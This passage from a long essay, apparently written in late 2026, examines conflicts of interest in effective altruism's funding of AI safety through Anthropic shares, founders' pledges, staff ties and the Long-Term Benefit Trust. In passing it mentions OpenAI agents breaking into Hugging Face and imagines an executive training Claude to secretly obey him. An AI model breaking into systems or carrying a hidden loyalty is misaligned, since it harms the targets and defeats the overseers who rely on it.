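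The sponsored studies, however, did no worse on the standard checks for bias, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Someone who checked only the methods would have found nothing wrong. Some of the gap may not be bias, since companies tend to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. The rest presumably comes from choices the checks don't cover, either what to compare or how to word the conclusion.

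*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also found that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials with only industry funding and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. This comparison doesn't include trials without industry funding, so it can't show the full size of the effect.

Auditing is closer to what people want from AI watchdogs. The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who send pollution readings to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with all 473 plants subject to this rule in two industrial regions. In the group that kept the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Unannounced rechecks found that 59% did, so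 more than half of the clean reports on that pollutant were probably wrong.

For the other half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, rechecked a fifth of the readings, and in the second year tied pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants cut their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one.

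The experiment tested the changes as a package, so nobody knows which of them mattered most. Gujarat's auditors were also often inventing numbers, which is very different from what critics accuse effective altruists of. But the same auditors became more honest when their arrangements changed, which makes it harder to defend a watchdog with industry ties by vouching for the people in it. With an AI lab's outside auditors, it makes sense to ask who chose them, who pays them and who can drop them before asking whether they mean well.

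### Does it help to declare a tie?

Openness about affiliation, which MacAskill recommends, is also the usual remedy for conflicts of interest. The experiments on it are rather discouraging.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) surveys several experiments on disclosing conflicts of interest. In the first, 147 students played either estimators, who guessed the value of coins in a jar, or advisers, who could inspect the jar closely and suggest a figure. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested $16.48. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high suggested $20.16 if the estimator didn't know this and $24.16 if a note beneath the advice disclosed it. Estimators who saw the note discounted the advice, but by too little, and their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 without the note.

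Disclosure probably made the advice worse for two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, and they may feel that it is fair to mislead someone who has been warned. When Sah repeated a later version of the experiment, which used house prices, advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. She found that disclosure had little effect on the judgement of the people they advised, but the combined data from both experiments showed that those people ended up with less money.

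Another experiment offered people a choice between two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers gained only if the chooser took the worse draw. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of choosers took it if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure made them trust the advice less but feel more pressure to take it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, trace part of this pressure to the fear that a refusal will look like an accusation, and they found the effect with non-financial conflicts as well. This could easily happen in AI policy, where advisers, officials and lab staff often know one another. The pressure fell when a third party disclosed the conflict privately, and when people could decide alone or after a delay. A legislator would therefore do better to learn about an adviser's Anthropic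 shares from a public register than from the adviser in person.

Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest reduced bias where advisers saw putting clients first as the norm, but increased it where they saw self-interest as the norm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are more sceptical of disclosure. They argue that experiments with encouraging results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas doctors with conflicts usually aren't. Those doctors seem the better comparison for effective altruists, most of whom surely believe what they say.

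Expert readers give somewhat less weight to work by people with industry ties. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (Leuz, Malani and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 17,000 articles in seven medical journals. When an author first disclosed a tie to a drug company, citations to that author's earlier work fell by up to 7%, and the drop was larger for little-known researchers than for famous ones. Nobody can say whether 7% is the right discount. The data also suggest that a ban on ties would exclude many strong researchers. Articles with declared ties had more than two and a half times as many citations as articles without, apparently because companies seek out the strongest researchers. Two leading journals that refused reviews or editorials by authors with such ties later relaxed the rule because they had trouble finding qualified people without them. A government that wanted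 advice on frontier AI only from people with no link to any lab might have the same trouble.

### Insiders and radical outsiders

People with access to the labs work alongside campaigners who want nothing to do with the labs, and each group can affect how the public sees the other. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 participants in all, that tested this. Participants read about an activist group whose aims and tactics varied between participants, and then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone.

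In the experiment on the climate movement, average support for the moderate group was 73.15 when the other group had damaged property and thrown stones, and 69.31 when it had held peaceful marches. The radical tactics made the moderates look more reasonable by contrast, but reduced support for the group that used them. Radical aims alone, such as ending all fossil fuel use within a year, made no difference to support for the moderates.

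If this carries over to AI, a campaign that merely demands a ban on superintelligence won't make effective altruists look moderate, though disruptive protest might. The gain was under four points, and participants read about the two groups one after the other, which favours contrast. The paper warns that the benefit could shrink or even reverse if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are really one. Hostile writers already do this to AI campaigns by presenting them as fronts for effective altruist money. The experiments also measured only public opinion, and a lab's executives may respond to different things, such as a colleague's private objection.

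### Which target, and which audience

A tie to Anthropic doesn't weaken every warning that a person gives. The table takes someone with savings, friends or a job there.

| Target of the warning | What giving it costs them | How to take their alarm | How to take their silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Money, friendships, perhaps a career | Very seriously, if they speak plainly | As weak reassurance |
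| A rival lab | Little, and Anthropic may gain | With caution until someone unconnected agrees | As fairly good reassurance |
| A government | A lot if it is Anthropic's customer or can punish the company, little if Anthropic is already fighting it | Depends on relations at the time | Depends on relations at the time |

Someone who has no stake in any lab but receives a grant from a donor with Anthropic shares would belong near the first two rows, with less to lose.

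Audiences also differ in how well they allow for such ties. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2003), in *Are small investors naïve?*, studied New York Stock Exchange trades from 1993 to 2002, using trade size to distinguish institutions from individuals. Large investors bought after "Buy" advice from independent analysts but ignored the same advice from analysts with banking ties. Small investors bought after both and lost money by doing so. They could have looked up which firms had no banking business, but they reacted less to tied analysts only after the scandals of 2001 and 2002, when the press covered those ties heavily.

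Officials who deal with the labs every week may be able to discount a warning from someone with ties to the industry by roughly the right amount. Most voters will probably ignore the ties until a scandal, and may then discount everything that person says. An Anthropic shareholder who criticises Anthropic could therefore convince the company's engineers, who can guess what the shareholder gave up by speaking, but fail to convince a trade unionist who has heard only that effective altruists have money in the company.

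## Dependence on billionaire donors and on Anthropic's shares

Few effective altruists own shares in Anthropic, but many more work for organisations that depend on grants. Most of the grant money for AI work has come from a few wealthy donors who have at some point held Anthropic shares. Now that the company is publicly traded, its founders and staff could soon give more than all the earlier donors combined.

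### The older donors

Effective altruism's most important donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Their Facebook fortune supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving had given away by September 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, and the organisation was on course to give $2 billion that year. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, puts the total since 2014 at more than $8 billion. Coefficient Giving's own count in November 2025 was only "more than $4 billion", so the newer totals probably include money promised but not yet paid. In July 2026, for instance, it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion.

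The movement's AI work depends heavily on this couple's money. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in early 2025 that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from their foundation, Good Ventures, through Coefficient Giving. Many groups got about 80% of their budget from this source. In *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, Jacob Davis counts nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants under long-term and existential risk, a category that includes pandemics as well as AI. Global health got about $150 million.

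Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a smaller donor who gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also helped found Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. The institute hasn't needed much of his money. *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary, 2026) notes that most of its funding came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave it $650 million in 2021. That probably makes it easier for the institute to demand binding rules for AI labs, which it does more vocally than most groups close to effective altruism.

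Sam Bankman-Fried's funding lasted less than a year. The Future Fund, the giving arm of his exchange FTX, which MacAskill advised, promised $160 million to various causes, according to Blunt in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. Recipients had to return some of the grants, and people who had left jobs to start AI safety projects had to compete for a smaller pool of money from older funders. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal charity, told Pollard that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. In AI safety, however, they had little choice but to do so, because Coefficient Giving was the main funder left.

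### What became of their Anthropic shares

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021, and Moskovitz joined it. FTX bought a stake for about $500 million the following year, which its bankruptcy administrators sold in 2024 for roughly $1.3 billion. It is unclear how much Tallinn still holds, but he has not behaved like a shareholder protecting the value of his shares. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking every lab to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months.

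The Moskovitz and Tuna stake is the one that matters now. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple had moved it into an unnamed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. This answers the charge of greed, but the movement may still have an interest in Anthropic's success. If that nonprofit pays for AI safety work, the budget for the work still rises with the company's value.

The secrecy also makes room for more damaging claims. Bass (2026), a hostile critic posting on X, asserts that Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, most of its portfolio. He concludes that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, cannot risk hurting the company. Outsiders can't check the figures, which wouldn't be enough to support the conclusion about METR anyway. The couple could end most of the guessing by naming the nonprofit that held the shares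 and saying whether it still does.

### What the founders and staff have promised

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and trading began on 19 November 2026. According to *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes 2026), the sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Each of its seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

Those pledges are easy to value because Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, lists every co-founder's holding from the company's filing. The holdings total about 1.686 billion shares, worth $139.9 billion at $83 each. The pledged 80% is about $112 billion, or some $16 billion per founder. The true figure is slightly lower because the count includes some options that the founders would have to pay to exercise. The count leaves out Benjamin Mann, who has been at Anthropic from the start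 and in 2019 published a blog post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". The filing doesn't class him as a co-founder or disclose his stake.

Three other large sums are going to charity. The staff figures in the table are a TechCrunch estimate scaled down to the listing price. Canelakes reports that estimate for a price of $95 a share.

| Source | Worth at $83 a share | Can anyone enforce it? |
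|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | No |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | $70 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and has set no date for giving the money out |
| Staff pledges | about $20 billion | Yes, at least for those who signed binding pledges or have already handed over the shares |
| Anthropic's match on staff pledges | about $46 billion | It follows from the staff pledges under the company's plan |

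The largest pledges, those of Anthropic's founders, are also the least secure. Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled when they will give or to whom. One founder, Dario Amodei, has made a start by moving about 4.6 million shares, worth some $380 million at the listing price, into donor-advised funds, accounts whose money can go only to charity. Those shares were about 2% of his holding, and he still votes them.

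The staff promises are firmer. About half of the company's 5,300 employees take part in its giving programme. For each share pledged, Anthropic adds three for longer-serving staff and one for newer staff. One employee has described making a legally binding pledge to give half their equity to charity, the most the match covers. In *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026), a former employee recalls an interviewer asking whether he would give two-thirds of his equity to charity, and being unsure whether the job depended on his answer.

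Very little of this money has moved yet. Most staff can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027. Money can also sit in donor-advised funds indefinitely, because the law sets no minimum payout.

Anthropic's founders can give away most of their shares without giving up their voting power. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that they jointly control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share. Each founder could give away 98% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing without losing any say in that vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, can appoint most of the directors, and this does limit the founders' power. But for anyone worried about power concentration, the pledges address the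 lesser part of the problem. Dario Amodei has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and his pledge is a serious response to that, but it doesn't reduce the founders' control of the shareholder vote.

### Why giving the money away leaves the conflict in place

The promises in the table cover about 3 billion shares, so each $1 fall in Anthropic's share price cuts the amount promised to charity by about $3 billion. That amount fell by about $70 billion between the first trade at $111.50 on 19 November and the close at $87.64 four days later, a loss equal to 35 years of Coefficient Giving's grants at the 2026 rate.

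Someone who plans to give away all the money from their Anthropic shares still has a reason to want the share price to rise. If they believe the money will save lives or prevent a catastrophe, that reason may feel like a duty, which makes it harder to resist than greed. One Anthropic employee has made a similar point publicly, arguing that their own shares added almost nothing to their bias because colleagues held far larger sums that would go to the same kinds of causes. Even without their own shares, the employee argued, they would have 99% as strong an altruistic motive for the company to succeed, and they thought most of their readers did too.

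The employee meant this as reassurance, and it is reassuring about personal greed. But it also extends the conflict of interest to effective altruists who own no shares, including someone who runs a malaria charity and hopes for a grant. The same employee thought that friends, a secure job and living in Berkeley or San Francisco bias people's judgement far more than shares do. That may well be right, although people with Anthropic shares usually have all of those too. The employee also reported never noticing the equity when arguing inside the company for costly safety measures. Another participant replied that people often fail to notice what influences them.

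The money for scrutinising labs has the same weakness. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if AI shares fall, the budget for auditing AI shrinks just as the case for auditing gets stronger. An accident at a lab could cause this. A charity can protect itself by selling donated shares as soon as it gets them and buying something unconnected to AI, but it can't do this while it is waiting for shares that donors can't yet transfer.

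### How critics could lose funding without anyone deciding it

In March 2026 a contributor to the movement's online forum described how this dependence could lead to capture without anyone intending it. In this account, effective altruists ranked AI safety among the most important causes, so some of them took jobs at AI companies. Anthropic became enormously valuable, which made those who worked there rich. They believe in giving but are busy, so they will take advice on where to give.

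Their advisers are few and know one another. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving has estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world do serious evaluation of AI safety grants. In November 2025 just three of them handled Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants, which came to more than $140 million that year. Coefficient Giving already invites donors with more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

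Donors and advisers who share an outlook will tend to favor the same groups. They will see a group as practical if it tests models for dangerous abilities or drafts rules that Anthropic could live with. They will see it as unrealistic if it wants Anthropic to stop or to answer to an outside authority. So the testing groups will hire more people than the campaigning groups, without anyone having to coordinate it. The forum post names PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, as a likely loser, along with parts of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and perhaps the Future of Life Institute.

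No outside measure of success corrects this pattern, because nobody can count the AI catastrophes a research group has prevented the way a malaria net charity can count the lives it saves. The people the field regards as experts therefore judge which safety work is good, and many of them work at labs or at groups with the same funders. Lab staff also adopt their employer's idea of what AI safety means, and to them this feels like learning. A commenter added that the selection begins earlier, because Anthropic hires people who already think that somebody careful should be building frontier AI.

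The contributor accuses nobody of bad faith, and admits that the weakest step in the argument is the one from many similar preferences to real capture, since a community that funds what it believes in is not captured merely because its members agree. Still, on the contributor's account, a watchdog can be captured even if it never has a damaging finding to hold back. The argument requires only that enough employees think alike for their total giving to lean one way. Some may well fund Anthropic's critics, as some people in the drug industry support that industry's critics.

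The argument is stronger than its author made it, because Anthropic matches its staff's gifts to charities. If an engineer pledges $100 in shares to a charity, the charity can receive $400, while $100 for a group that lobbies for binding law brings only $100. American charities may publish policy proposals and do a limited amount of lobbying, so critics can still benefit from the match. But the company's rules make the kind of criticism most likely to bind it up to four times as expensive for its staff to support, whatever they believe.

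### The predictions, and the evidence so far

The forum post predicts that over the following five years, money from Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding. It also predicts that groups calling for binding limits on frontier AI will grow more slowly than the rest of the field, and that METR will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic unless it finds plenty of government or other outside money. The author would accept being wrong if non-industry sources supplied more than half of the funding and watchdogs' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

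The 40% threshold is probably too easy to reach. Suppose, for illustration, that all other donors and governments together gave AI safety nonprofits $500 million a year. Anthropic money would pass 40% of the total at about $334 million a year, or half of one per cent of the staff pledges and match at the listing price. Passing the threshold would show dependence, but a field can depend on a donor and still criticise them. The percentage will also be hard to measure, because some Good Ventures money may already come from Anthropic shares.

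The growth of groups that want binding limits is a better test, though legal restrictions complicate it. American foundations can't fund election campaigns and face tight limits on lobbying, so campaigning groups might grow slowly even if every donor admired them. It would be fairer to compare charities of the same legal type, some urging binding limits and others only improving voluntary safeguards. As the author says, METR's budget could rise or fall for unrelated reasons. The condition about binding constraints is hard to meet because it requires governments to act, and they might not, however independent the watchdogs were.

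No test can be very informative before the shares begin to move in spring 2027, and the early evidence is mixed. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Good Ventures has also stopped funding MIRI, which wants frontier development to halt. But according to Todd, Good Ventures dropped many Republican-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the United States and research on the welfare of digital minds at around the same time. That looks more like general caution about reputation than protection of one lab. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

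Berger can cite Redwood Research, a nonprofit to which Coefficient Giving granted $36 million in November 2025. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software site Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. This was serious independent scrutiny, but OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, so Anthropic's supporters had little to lose from it.

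The better counterexample is the Center for AI Safety, which led the November 2026 statement against Anthropic despite having taken money in its early years from Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder. It may have felt free to speak partly because it no longer relied on that funder. If so, the lesson is to help groups find other income as they grow.

### What the prospect of money does to people

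The prospect of money can change a movement. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, Abraham Rowe (2026) writes that he felt in the spring of 2026 as he had in the months before FTX collapsed. During those months he drafted a forum post warning that the movement's standards were slipping, but he didn't publish it and later regretted that. He considers Anthropic very different from FTX and describes it as a legitimate company doing important work, with many generous people in it, but the atmosphere reminds him of 2022.

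Rowe was leaving his job to start a charity with a narrow aim. Every comparison he and others had made on paper favoured this choice, yet he kept getting the message that he should take a better-paid job and live in San Francisco. Someone told him that living there could increase his influence over the future by 10 to 1,000 times. Rowe finds it suspicious that the best-paid and most prestigious choice should also do the most good. He says that many people he knows now spend more time trying to influence Anthropic staff than working out how to do good.

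These are one person's impressions, and he says he may just fit in less well than he used to. But they are relevant to whether the movement would confront Anthropic, because people courting a company's staff have a reason not to offend them. Stock, who is much less sympathetic, says that utilitarians easily persuade themselves that what benefits them benefits everyone.

The replies to Rowe's essay show why the movement finds this hard to discuss. Nick Laing, who works in global health in Uganda, complained that people on the forum want to argue only about the substance of a claim and dislike anyone raising a conflict of interest. Ben West said he knew of few cases in which AI money had corrupted someone, since the people critics cite had mostly held unusual views from the start. A third participant answered that clever effective altruists corrupted by money would still look like thoughtful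 people with good reasons, so West's standard of proof would miss most cases. That seems right, and it is a good reason to examine how people's financial arrangements affect what they do instead of trying to judge their sincerity.

Rowe suggests separating kinds of power in the movement, so that large donors don't also gain cultural standing and admired figures don't also control a lot of money. He doubts that ordinary members could bring this about. Marcus Abramovitch, in the same discussion, asks funders to publish more of their reasoning and to stop treating the amount of money moved as a measure of success. He also advises anyone who gains influence to have an old friend, with no incentive to agree with them, tell them when they are going wrong.

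### Living at a donor's discretion

The philosophical objection would hold even if every donor behaved perfectly. Blunt, who teaches international relations at the University of Sydney, writes in the republican tradition of political philosophy. In that tradition, you are unfree if someone else has uncontrolled power over you, however kindly they use it.

Blunt asks readers to imagine that a billionaire offers them a far better life than they could otherwise have, on condition that they become his slave. The billionaire has a decent reputation and promises to use his power only for their good. Blunt would refuse, and expects most people to, because a right that depends on somebody's goodwill is only a privilege. He thinks effective altruists have no answer to this because they treat power as a tool and ask only whether people use it well. The main limit they place on power is a rule against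 doing harm, which he compares to the American laws against excessive cruelty to slaves. Slaves could not go to court, so those laws depended on the conscience of their owners.

Blunt calls the result the "despotism trap". Constraints on power look like obstacles to doing good, so well-meaning people remove them one at a time, until only their own character keeps them from abusing that power. His example is the movement's early frugality, which had limited what its leaders could do with other people's money. Arguments about effectiveness displaced that norm, and by his account Open Philanthropy granted £17 million for an English manor house as a headquarters. MacAskill worried about how such spending looked, but Blunt thinks the real loss was a constraint on power.

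His description fits Good Ventures' withdrawal from several fields better than it fits the manor house. The groups that lost their funding could neither vote on the decisions nor appeal them. The decisions may have been sound, and a private donor is entitled to change direction, but such a change could close an organisation that gets 80% of its income from one source. A movement that accepts this unchecked power over its own organisations is in an awkward position when it tells the head of an AI lab that good intentions are no substitute for checks.

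Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research, objects to where the money comes from as well as to who controls it. She argues that AI companies launder their reputations through philanthropy, and that longtermism has given them a moral excuse for building ever more powerful systems while neglecting the harm they do now. Her remedy is to keep private money out of journalism, politics and education. Her doubt in April 2026 that language models would become agents has held up poorly, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three months later, but her argument about money doesn't depend on it. Extending her remedy to AI safety research would do serious harm, though, since Berger says that groups such as Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy, and that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

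One decent reply to Blunt is that a grantee isn't a slave, because it can refuse the money or look for another funder. How much this helps depends on whether other funders exist, so the republican objection seems to be an argument for many funders rather than for none. Berger offers another defence, that philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical case that might not win a majority, such as the welfare of farmed animals. This works much less well for power concentration, because preventing rule by a few people needs the consent and effort of a great many others, and a campaign that can't win a majority has probably failed.

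Carla Zoe Cremer, a critic from inside the movement, proposed that its organisations adopt more democratic control, whistleblower protection, and internal checks and balances. Blunt wrote that they had not done so. Whistleblower protection would be the easiest of these to adopt and the most useful against capture, because an adviser who saw a funder turn down one of Anthropic's critics for the wrong reasons could say so and keep their job.

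### Safeguards

The person who made the capture argument didn't know what conflict-of-interest rules Coefficient Giving had and asked anyone who did to explain them. When Coefficient Giving, under its old name, made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed the personal ties between its then head and the lab's staff. But the experiments on advisers suggest that disclosure does little on its own. A stronger rule would keep anyone who holds Anthropic shares, or whose partner does, out of decisions about the company's critics. Publishing which critics applied and failed, with their permission, would also let others look for a pattern.

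Recipients can protect themselves by refusing money, and their policies varied a good deal when Transformer asked about them in March 2026.

| Organisation | What it does | Policy on lab money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests models for dangerous abilities | Refuses gifts from AI companies, their executives and people it works with on major risk decisions; says it is stricter in practice |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Publishes Transformer | Refuses gifts from frontier labs and from their employees |
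| Epoch AI | Tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large labs |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | Research and advocacy | No published policy on gifts from lab employees |

Even METR's rule may not cover an engineer who doesn't work with METR, or a donation that has passed through an adviser's pooled fund. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on what safeguards it applies as its models grow more dangerous, requires that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision, has observed that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares but depends on donations of them would seem to comply with the rule while defeating its purpose.

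Other funders would reduce this dependence more than any rule would. Governments now pay for AI safety institutes, and the Hewlett, MacArthur, Sloan and Templeton foundations have begun to fund work on AI. Coefficient Giving has admitted that it holds "a concentrated share" of the field's funding and has urged other funders to join it and correct its blind spots. It has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors do two to five times as much good per dollar as its own next grant, partly because it can't easily fund them itself.

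Small donors can support lobbying groups and controversial campaigns that large foundations avoid, because their gifts don't put a foundation's legal status or reputation at risk. Ten thousand people giving $2,000 a year would raise $20 million, which is 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026 but enough to run several campaigning groups. No shareholder could close those groups by withdrawing funding. Thousands of effective altruists have already pledged a tenth of their income, so the movement could do this soon if they chose to.

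The founders could do the most. They could make their pledges binding and give some of their shares to trustees with no ties to Anthropic, with instructions to sell them and spend a fixed part of the proceeds on outside scrutiny of frontier labs, including Anthropic. This would resemble the central pool that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest, because the company being examined could no longer choose or drop its examiners. But little would change if the founders picked the trustees from the 30 to 60 people who now advise on AI safety grants.

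## Jobs, family ties and access at frontier labs

Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the largest grantmaker in effective altruism, now works on safety policy at Anthropic, where his wife is president. Other people from the movement have taken jobs there or helped choose its directors. Their main defence is that access lets them improve a lab that would otherwise build the same technology with less care. Readers can check that defence against what the company has done about power concentration.

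### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

Karnofsky had ties to Anthropic's founders before the company existed. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that he and Dario Amodei were once roommates, and that he and Daniela Amodei lived with Dario while they were engaged. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and served on OpenAI's board. In 2024, as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he argued for "if-then commitments", promises by a lab to add safeguards or stop if its models gain a dangerous ability. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of such commitments. Anthropic didn't announce the hire, and the press reported it only after he updated his LinkedIn profile.

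Karnofsky has a very large conflict of interest. His wife Daniela Amodei's stake in Anthropic is worth about $20 billion at the listing price, and even with her pledge, the couple's wealth and their giving both depend on a company whose limits he helps to write. Few outsiders know as much about such limits as he does, and he may well be sincere. Still, the conflict makes his approval of Anthropic weak evidence, though a warning from him would be strong evidence.

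Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, made a similar move in November 2025. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and had led the team on which Davidson and Finnveden studied AI-enabled coups. He left to help write Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants its AI model to have.

Carlsmith publicly explained why he joined Anthropic. He thought the company was probably good for the world, because a frontier lab can support regulation, show others how to test for danger and publish evidence that outsiders can't gather. He judged that these benefits outweighed the company's part in speeding up the race, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. He also thought people could do good work inside a harmful organisation, so whether Anthropic was good for the world didn't settle whether he should join. He thought there was a double-digit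 percentage chance that companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future, and said that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

Anthropic agreed that he could publish freely on most subjects if he made clear that he spoke only for himself, but he needs the company's approval to publish anything specifically about his own work there. That is unfortunate, because his work on Claude is the subject on which outsiders most need an insider's account. He also said he would neither defend Anthropic's conduct nor feel obliged to speak up whenever he disagreed with it. This was honest, and it means readers can infer almost nothing from his silence about a decision.

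He accepted shares for the time being, which led to an argument about whether someone in his position should. One participant thought that shares might help him persuade colleagues, who would lose money too, but not help him persuade the public, because many people already think talk of extinction is a way to sell AI.

### What Anthropic's leaders say about the movement

Anthropic's leaders describe a looser relationship. Daniela Amodei told Wired in March 2025, two months after her husband joined the company, that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it was a bit outdated. AFP reported that Dario Amodei has since denied any link to the movement. They have an obvious reason to distance themselves, since the Trump administration treats the movement as an opponent, though people also drift away from ideas they held in their twenties.

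People's appointments are better evidence of their ties to effective altruism than what they call themselves. When Daniela Amodei gave that interview, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism was one of the trustees who could elect some of Anthropic's directors. Amodei would have been more convincing if she had acknowledged this and explained how much influence it gave the movement.

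### Who has sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company wanted trustees with no financial stake in it to choose most of its directors. Ordinary directors answer to shareholders, but advanced AI could do great harm to people who have no shares in the company and no contract with it. Anthropic therefore wanted some directors to answer to trustees who would also weigh the public's interests, particularly in extreme situations. It did not expect the trustees to interfere in everyday business.

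The table lists the trustees up to October 2026.

| Trustee | On the Trust | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Since 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, earlier a managing director of GiveWell |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity that GiveWell has funded |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of Effective Ventures US, then of the Centre for Effective Altruism |
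| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, where METR began |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Head of the RAND Corporation, a research body that has taken Open Philanthropy money |
| Richard Fontaine | Since 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Former justice of California's Supreme Court |
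| Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | Former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Chris Stubbs | Since October 2026 | Harvard astrophysicist |

The movement was well represented on the Trust at first, but its influence didn't last. Robinson and Bahl left together in January 2026. In Anthropic (2026), Shah thanked them for helping to appoint two directors, Jay Kreps and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The Trust later appointed two more, the head of the drug company Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. None of the four made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

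That may not make a power grab any harder to prevent. People who have run or overseen large institutions know how executives get around their boards, and a board full of Karnofsky's former colleagues would have found it harder to confront his wife and brother-in-law. But directors who have run or overseen such institutions probably wouldn't know how to look for a hidden loyalty in a model, so they would depend on staff or outside auditors to find one.

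Cuéllar's departure is more worrying. He left the Trust after seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees hold no shares, but a trustee who might want a senior job at the company has a reason not to annoy its executives. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on anyone. Anthropic could deal with the problem by barring trustees from working for it until some years after they leave.

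### What the Trust can do now that Anthropic is public

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before it sold shares, says the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of directors through a special class of stock. The Trust has no vote on other shareholder business. The founders, with 50.1% of the vote, decide that business and elect the remaining directors.

If the trustees learnt that an executive had trained Claude to secretly obey him, they couldn't halt the model's release themselves. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected to overrule or dismiss the executive, or replace them with directors who would. This could work only if somebody told the trustees in time and the rest of the company did not stop them.

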